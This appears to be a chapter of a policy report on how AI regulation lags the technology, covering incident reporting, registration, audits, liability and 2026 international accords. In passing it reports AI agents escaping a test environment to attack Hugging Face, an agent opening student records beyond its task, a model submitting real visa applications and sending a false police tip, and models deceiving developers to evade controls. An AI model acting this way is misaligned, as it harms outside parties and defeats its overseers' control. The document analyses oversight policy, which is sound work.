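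California already requires a company to get a permit before it tests a driverless car on a public road, long before the car carries a paying passenger, because a test car can hit a pedestrian as easily as a taxi can. An AI company needs no comparable permit to give an experimental agent internet access, although that is when people outside the company are first exposed to the agent.

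## Can laws and institutions keep up with AI at full speed?

A permit for experimental agents would require a new law, and legislators tend to pass laws years after a problem appears. Amodei warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a country of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to act.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The British researcher David Collingridge described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can still change it cheaply, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Chemists developed CFCs, for example, around 1930 as a safe replacement for poisonous refrigerants, and nobody suspected until the 1970s that they damaged the ozone layer. By then, CFCs were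 in refrigerators and spray cans all over the world.

Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected AI to become dangerous but didn't know what form the danger would take. A detailed law might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real risks, so Anthropic supported laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. He now considers the risks clear enough for binding rules. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call the same problem an "evidence dilemma" and also recommend starting with laws that produce evidence.

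Collingridge advised people to prefer choices they can reverse. This supports keeping a new model on its developer's servers for a while before publishing the weights. But ignorance explains only some of the failures of 2026. In others, people knew enough to act but were too slow. Anthropic had announced what its model could do to software months before the PHP emergency, and OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet.

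### How long one rule took

The European Union's AI Act is an extreme case of legal delay. Its most detailed duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or mark exams. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible.

| Date | The high-risk duties | An OpenAI model of the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes them | GPT-3 |
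| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the act | GPT-4 |
| August 2024 | The act comes into force, with two years to prepare for most of these duties | GPT-4o |
| August 2026 | The original starting date passes after an amendment postpones it | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| December 2027 | The postponed duties begin to apply | Not yet known |

Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reported in early August that the act's first major amendment was coming into force. The whole process will have taken more than six and a half years. The 16-month postponement alone is about three times as long as an open-weight model typically needs to match a closed one. The delay had a practical reason, since the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready.

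The original proposal also had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. Negotiators added these rules later, and the rules have applied since August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT came out. That is much faster, but still slow compared with the pace of model development.

California moved even faster. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, about a year after it was introduced. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report certain incidents. Ziosi and colleagues note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. But California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. Legislators can apparently keep up reasonably well when they only require companies to disclose their practices, but they are much slower to agree on what those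 practices must be.

### Registering frontier models

Some rules would give governments more control without requiring anyone to slow down. Anna August, who audits AI systems, proposes three in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (Noema, 2026). Governments would make companies register frontier models before deployment, report incidents by a fixed legal deadline, and admit independent auditors to their test environments. She thinks a pause is unlikely because no company or country can risk stopping first.

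The simplest measure is registration, in which a company tells a public authority that a model exists, who is responsible for it, and what tests it has passed. Unlike a licence, registration doesn't require the company to wait for permission. Civil aircraft are a precedent. Each carries a registration mark, so an investigator can quickly find its owner. Hugging Face didn't know for days whose AI agents had attacked it. A similar register of agents might have helped, but only if the agents had also carried identification.

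The EU and China already require companies to report some AI systems to the government. In the EU, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks if it trains a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁵ computing operations. China has made companies register many public chatbots since 2023. In the US, an executive order called for a definition of "covered frontier models" by 1 August 2026. Faegre Drinker (2026) reported in September that the White House had not disclosed the definition, though it said it had finished on time, so outsiders can't tell which models are covered.

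A fixed computing threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve. Suppose training a model with a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, the threshold in California's law, and better algorithms cut the number needed by two-thirds each year. After two years, a company could train a model with the same capability using about 10²⁵ operations, far below the threshold. Regulators would have to lower the threshold every year, which would bring many more companies under the law, or add tests of what a model can do.

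A requirement to register AI systems before public release would not have covered the OpenAI research model that helped attack Hugging Face, so companies would have to register capable agents before using them for internal tasks.

### Reporting incidents by a deadline

For incident reporting to work, a government has to define which events count, who must report them, to whom, and how soon. Other fields already have reporting deadlines. Under European data protection law, a company generally has 72 hours to report a breach of personal data, and American banks have 36 hours to tell their regulator about a serious computer failure or attack.

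Few AI rules set both a reporting deadline and a penalty for missing it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found only three such provisions in 20 jurisdictions outside the US and China, and two of them come from the EU. California, which the study didn't cover, gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York has adopted California's definition of a reportable incident, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).

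That definition is too narrow for the incidents of 2026. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or injury. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) finds one trigger in California's law that doesn't require confirmed harm: a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. California officials decided that the attack on Hugging Face didn't qualify, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified European authorities, but EU law didn't require an independent investigation or make the company share the lessons with its competitors.

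#### Near misses

August found a smaller example at a university. The university had installed an AI agent to answer general questions, such as those about term dates, and the agent had begun opening students' personal records, though it did nothing more with them. The engineers fixed the fault without making an official record, and no rule required one. This was a near miss, a failure that could have caused harm but didn't. Under the EU's rules, it wouldn't count as a serious incident even if the system were high-risk.

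Near-miss reports are valuable because near misses are much more common than cases of serious harm. Suppose a fault occurs 50 times a year across the industry and causes serious harm one time in 100. A regulator who hears only about serious harm will wait two years on average for the first case. One who also hears about near misses will get a report almost every week and could warn other companies within a month or two.

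The US government has begun to collect such reports, but only from companies that volunteer them. In October, NSA (2026) announced guidance on training and testing advanced agents, written with the standards agency NIST and the cybersecurity agency CISA. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent, without instructions, takes significant actions that defeat its operator's safeguards. The incident counts even if it harms nobody outside the company. Near misses have their own definition and reporting channels.

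One of Anthropic's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy didn't load. The model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Nobody had hacked the model, and the department processed none of the applications, so a reporting system designed for break-ins or injuries could easily have missed the incident.

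#### What a deadline can't do

A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident does not shorten the time before discovery. OpenAI had found its agent's breach of the Medicare portal by day 54 but told the Australian agency only on day 83. A 72-hour deadline would have brought the warning forward to about day 57, still almost two months after the breach. Hoefer describes another case in which nearly all the delay came before discovery. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. A reporting duty therefore needs to be paired with a duty to keep reliable records and check them promptly.

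Companies may also hesitate to write an honest report, because a plaintiff or prosecutor could use it against them. Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to send reports of mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. GovAI wants governments to try a similar "safe harbor" for AI companies. It would have to exclude deliberate violations, and it shouldn't stop injured people from suing. Otherwise a company could escape responsibility by reporting the harm first.

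Open-weight models are harder to cover with incident reporting because the developer can't see what a model does on somebody else's computer, and the user may be the one causing the trouble. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) therefore calls for independent reporting on open models and agents. It cites a demonstration at the University of Toronto in which freely available models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining compulsory reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from the public.

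The people who have to read incident reports could receive more than they can handle. August mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents by late September. If an official needed one hour to assess each report, 20,000 reports would occupy about 11 people for a year. That is affordable, but a small state office might not have 11 people with the necessary skills. Open-source maintainers also struggled to keep up with Glasswing's reports.

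### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Reports depend on what a company notices and chooses to write down. An independent auditor can check both by examining the company's records, testing its models and safeguards, and comparing the results with the company's claims. August wants audits to include test environments, because an audit limited to released products would have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

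Technical methods can make audits more reliable. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test arrangement in which Google can't see the evaluator's questions, so it can't train its model to answer them. It also describes AVERI, an organisation that former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026. AVERI proposes grading audits by four levels of assurance. Without such levels, a company could call both a two-day visit and a six-month investigation an audit.

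Financial auditing shows how evaluators can lose their independence. The American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. Congress then restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their clients and created a public body to inspect auditors. AI has no equivalent body yet, and AI companies choose and pay most of their evaluators.

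An auditor who visits briefly may also miss the most important events. The agents' activity at OpenAI lasted 12 days, from when they got online to the end of the tests. An auditor on site for ten days at a random time of year would have had about a 6 per cent chance of being there for any of it. The auditor could examine the records later, but by then the attack would be over.

Embedded evaluators solve that problem by working permanently inside the company, with roughly the same access as an employee. The US already stations inspectors at nuclear power plants and examiners at its largest banks. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. An evaluator at OpenAI in June could have questioned the decision to let the tests continue after the security alarm. If the evaluator could also have called a regulator with the power to stop the tests, the attack in July might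 not have happened.

Evaluators can still find a problem without getting it fixed. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's supervisors had identified many of its weaknesses but hadn't forced it to fix them in time. Evaluators who spend years inside a company can also come to share its views. Rotating them and paying them from a common fund would help. At Anthropic, the arrangement is voluntary, so the company could end it if it became inconvenient.

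#### An aviation authority for AI

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei would give these inspections legal force. Outside experts would test every model above a computing threshold for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He bases this on the Federal Aviation Administration, which has to certify an aircraft design before airlines can use it. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) also groups frontier AI with aviation and nuclear power as sectors where failures could threaten national security.

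Aviation regulation is an encouraging precedent for safety but not for speed. The US Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft. It has also relied heavily on manufacturers' engineers because it lacks enough experts, which contributed to its failure to recognise the danger in the Boeing 737 Max. Two crashes killed 346 people before regulators grounded the plane. An AI regulator would have even more trouble hiring experts, because they can earn far more at the companies it would inspect. It could keep up only if it tested for a few specific dangers within weeks, as AISI does for hacking, and left most other questions to existing regulators.

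### Liability and insurance

If companies had to pay for the harm their AI causes, they would have a reason to prevent it even where no regulator had written a rule. Most would buy insurance, and insurers could reward good security by charging careful companies less. This avoids part of the Collingridge dilemma, because legislators can decide who pays for harms without having to predict each one.

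Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, gives two precedents for safety checks driven by insurers. Marine insurers needed to know which ships were likely to sink, and Lloyd's Register inspected ships long before governments regulated them. In 1894, fire insurers paid for Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical devices because nobody else was doing it. Ships sank and buildings burned often enough for insurers to learn what made them safe, but insurers have little experience of AI agents. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes claims involving generative AI from ordinary business policies. Incident reports would give insurers better data.

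In the US, people harmed by AI can already sue under ordinary negligence law, but they may struggle to prove what went wrong inside a model. In the EU, new product liability rules will treat software as a product, so a person injured by a defective AI system won't have to prove that its maker was careless. The rules apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. In 2025 the EU dropped a separate proposal on AI liability.

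Liability works badly for the largest harms. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the company can lose at most the $500 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is $5 billion. It therefore has a financial reason to prevent only a tenth of the expected harm. No insurer would cover the remaining $4.5 trillion, and nobody could sue after a catastrophe that left no survivors.

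The liability rules for nuclear power offer a partial remedy. American law requires reactor owners to buy private insurance and to share any accident costs above that coverage, up to a total of about $16 billion. This gives each owner a reason to care about the others' safety. A similar pool could cover a multibillion-dollar cyberattack by AI agents if the company responsible could be identified. It would do little about attackers who use open-weight models from foreign developers.

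### What governments had agreed by December 2026

President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, and American agencies now use it too. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control that the companies accepted: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives all their reports.

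The accord is two pages long and creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summarizes its terms similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord may still have some effect, because a company that has publicly promised outside audits will find it embarrassing to refuse them. But a company that signed and dislikes the results can change auditors, and nobody can fine the company.

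In October, the White House's new AI task force told developers they must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a defence official in charge of designing a process. The task force still hadn't settled what the requirement would mean in practice, and as late as 30 November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies were deciding how, when and what to report.

The White House also took steps in September to set up an incident hotline with China. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US and the Soviet Union installed a direct link so that each could explain an accident before the other mistook it for an attack. An AI hotline could do the same if a swarm of agents from one country broke into the other's power grid, but only if the country the agents came from knew about them and was willing to admit it.

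At a broader meeting in Paris, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) points out that they set no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the US, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

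Other governments have only made proposals. In October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested an international trial of incident reporting (AsiaOne 2026, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*). Australia has proposed making companies report "rogue AI" incidents (cmwlsn 2026, *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*). Al Jazeera reported on 23 November that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year. A week later, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the prime minister's office, Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on oversight, incident disclosure and independent checks when it leads the G20 in 2027.

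| Measure | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, with fines, though the high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| Federal incident guidance | No |
| White House accord | No |
| US–China hotline | No, it is a channel between governments |
| Paris Call | No |
| Singaporean, Australian, British and UN proposals | Not unless governments turn them into law |

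The binding rules come from the EU, a few American states and China. They also affect companies elsewhere, since a company that wants to sell a model in Europe has to follow European rules wherever it trained the model. But the rules mostly require risk management and disclosure, and no international agreement on this list lets inspectors enter a company without its consent.

### Extraordinary powers or resilience

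Governments could act faster if they used emergency powers. An executive order can take only days, and in June the US government took two leading models offline without waiting for Congress to pass a law. The journalist Derek Thompson disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about whether such powers should become the normal response to AI.

Thompson agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan that AI has so far affected the economy much as earlier technologies did, but he is more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. AI can acquire dangerous abilities that its developers didn't expect, and he thinks this could justify extraordinary rules that stop companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan reply that he doesn't make clear what these rules would be or where they would end.

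On one scale, a measure is more extraordinary if it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated a harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for it, or bypasses the normal democratic process. Voluntary tests before release score low, and export controls on chips are a modest measure. A licence for every new model, or a ban on publishing open weights, would score much higher.

Their main argument is that strong restrictions would gain little time and have serious drawbacks. Like Toner, they expect that a government trying to keep dangerous capabilities in few hands would have to keep extending its control. They add that a single discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the policy, and that the damage would be worse if the country had neglected its other defences. The next powerful technology would also bring demands for the same powers.

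They also point to restrictions that would have been mistakes. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions online. The final law covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. The government also restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later dropped most of the export controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

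Resilience works wherever the attack comes from. When worms spread across the early internet, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and improved their patching, and governments didn't need to ban computers. Programs that search for flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and defenders have benefited because they can use them too. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful and that teenagers brought down major websites before defences improved. They want similar help now for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, along with better screening of DNA orders.

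They are probably right that resilience is less intrusive. A hospital can keep good backups without taking away anyone's freedom, unlike Bostrom's worldwide surveillance, which would take away a great deal. It is also plausible that resilience would be less burdensome, but they don't estimate the burden of either policy. The comparison with older flaw-finding programs is weaker, because those programs produced reports for people to read, whereas an AI agent can find a flaw, write the attack and carry it out by itself. Glasswing gave defenders the new tool first, but most of the open-source flaws they reported still had no known patch seven months later.

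The essay is also about misuse and barely covers an agent that escapes during a test. In that case, a rule would restrict the company responsible for the danger. Requiring that company to secure its test environment is much easier to justify than restricting its products because a criminal might use them.

Thompson's position is strongest for a danger that appears suddenly and could kill millions. Then a delay of even a few months could justify extraordinary powers, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that temporary limits on access may help. These powers would be safer if a legislature wrote them in advance, limited them to named dangers, and made them expire after a few months unless it renewed them. Amodei proposes a version of this, limiting the power to block models to four risks and asking for protection against political favouritism.

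### Money and people

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have neglected resilience. Building resilience requires many agencies and local bodies to work together, which is very difficult in the United States because policymaking has accumulated so many procedures and chances for a veto. Restricting a few companies is easier, and it feels fairer because they created the risk.

Nobody publishes a total for spending on resilience to AI, but there are figures for parts of it besides the UK AI Security Institute's £4 million in grants. The largest American programme designed to help state and local governments with cybersecurity provided $1 billion from 2022 to 2025, or $250 million a year. The country has about 90,000 local governments, so each would have received less than $3,000 a year even if the states had kept nothing. That probably wouldn't pay for a month of a security expert's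 time. Stargate's pledges come to $125 billion a year, 500 times the programme's annual funding.

Staff may be harder to find than money. CISA, which helps American organisations defend their networks, lost about a third of its workforce in 2025. In July 2026 the government announced Gold Eagle, a broad system for coordinating the many software flaws that AI was finding. By mid-August, Faegre Drinker reported, CISA had reduced Gold Eagle to a service that sorts reports and removes duplicates before passing them to an existing platform. This is useful, but people still have to write and install the patches. Commentators doubted that the platform's staff could handle so many reports.

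Governments can fund some defences without a new law on AI. A health department can pay hospitals to test their backups, and a city can move its website to a host that installs patches quickly. Officials don't have to know what the next model can do, so such spending is one of the few ways round the Collingridge dilemma. But they have to approve it at least a budget year in advance, and at the present speed of AI, two or three generations of open-weight models are released in that time.
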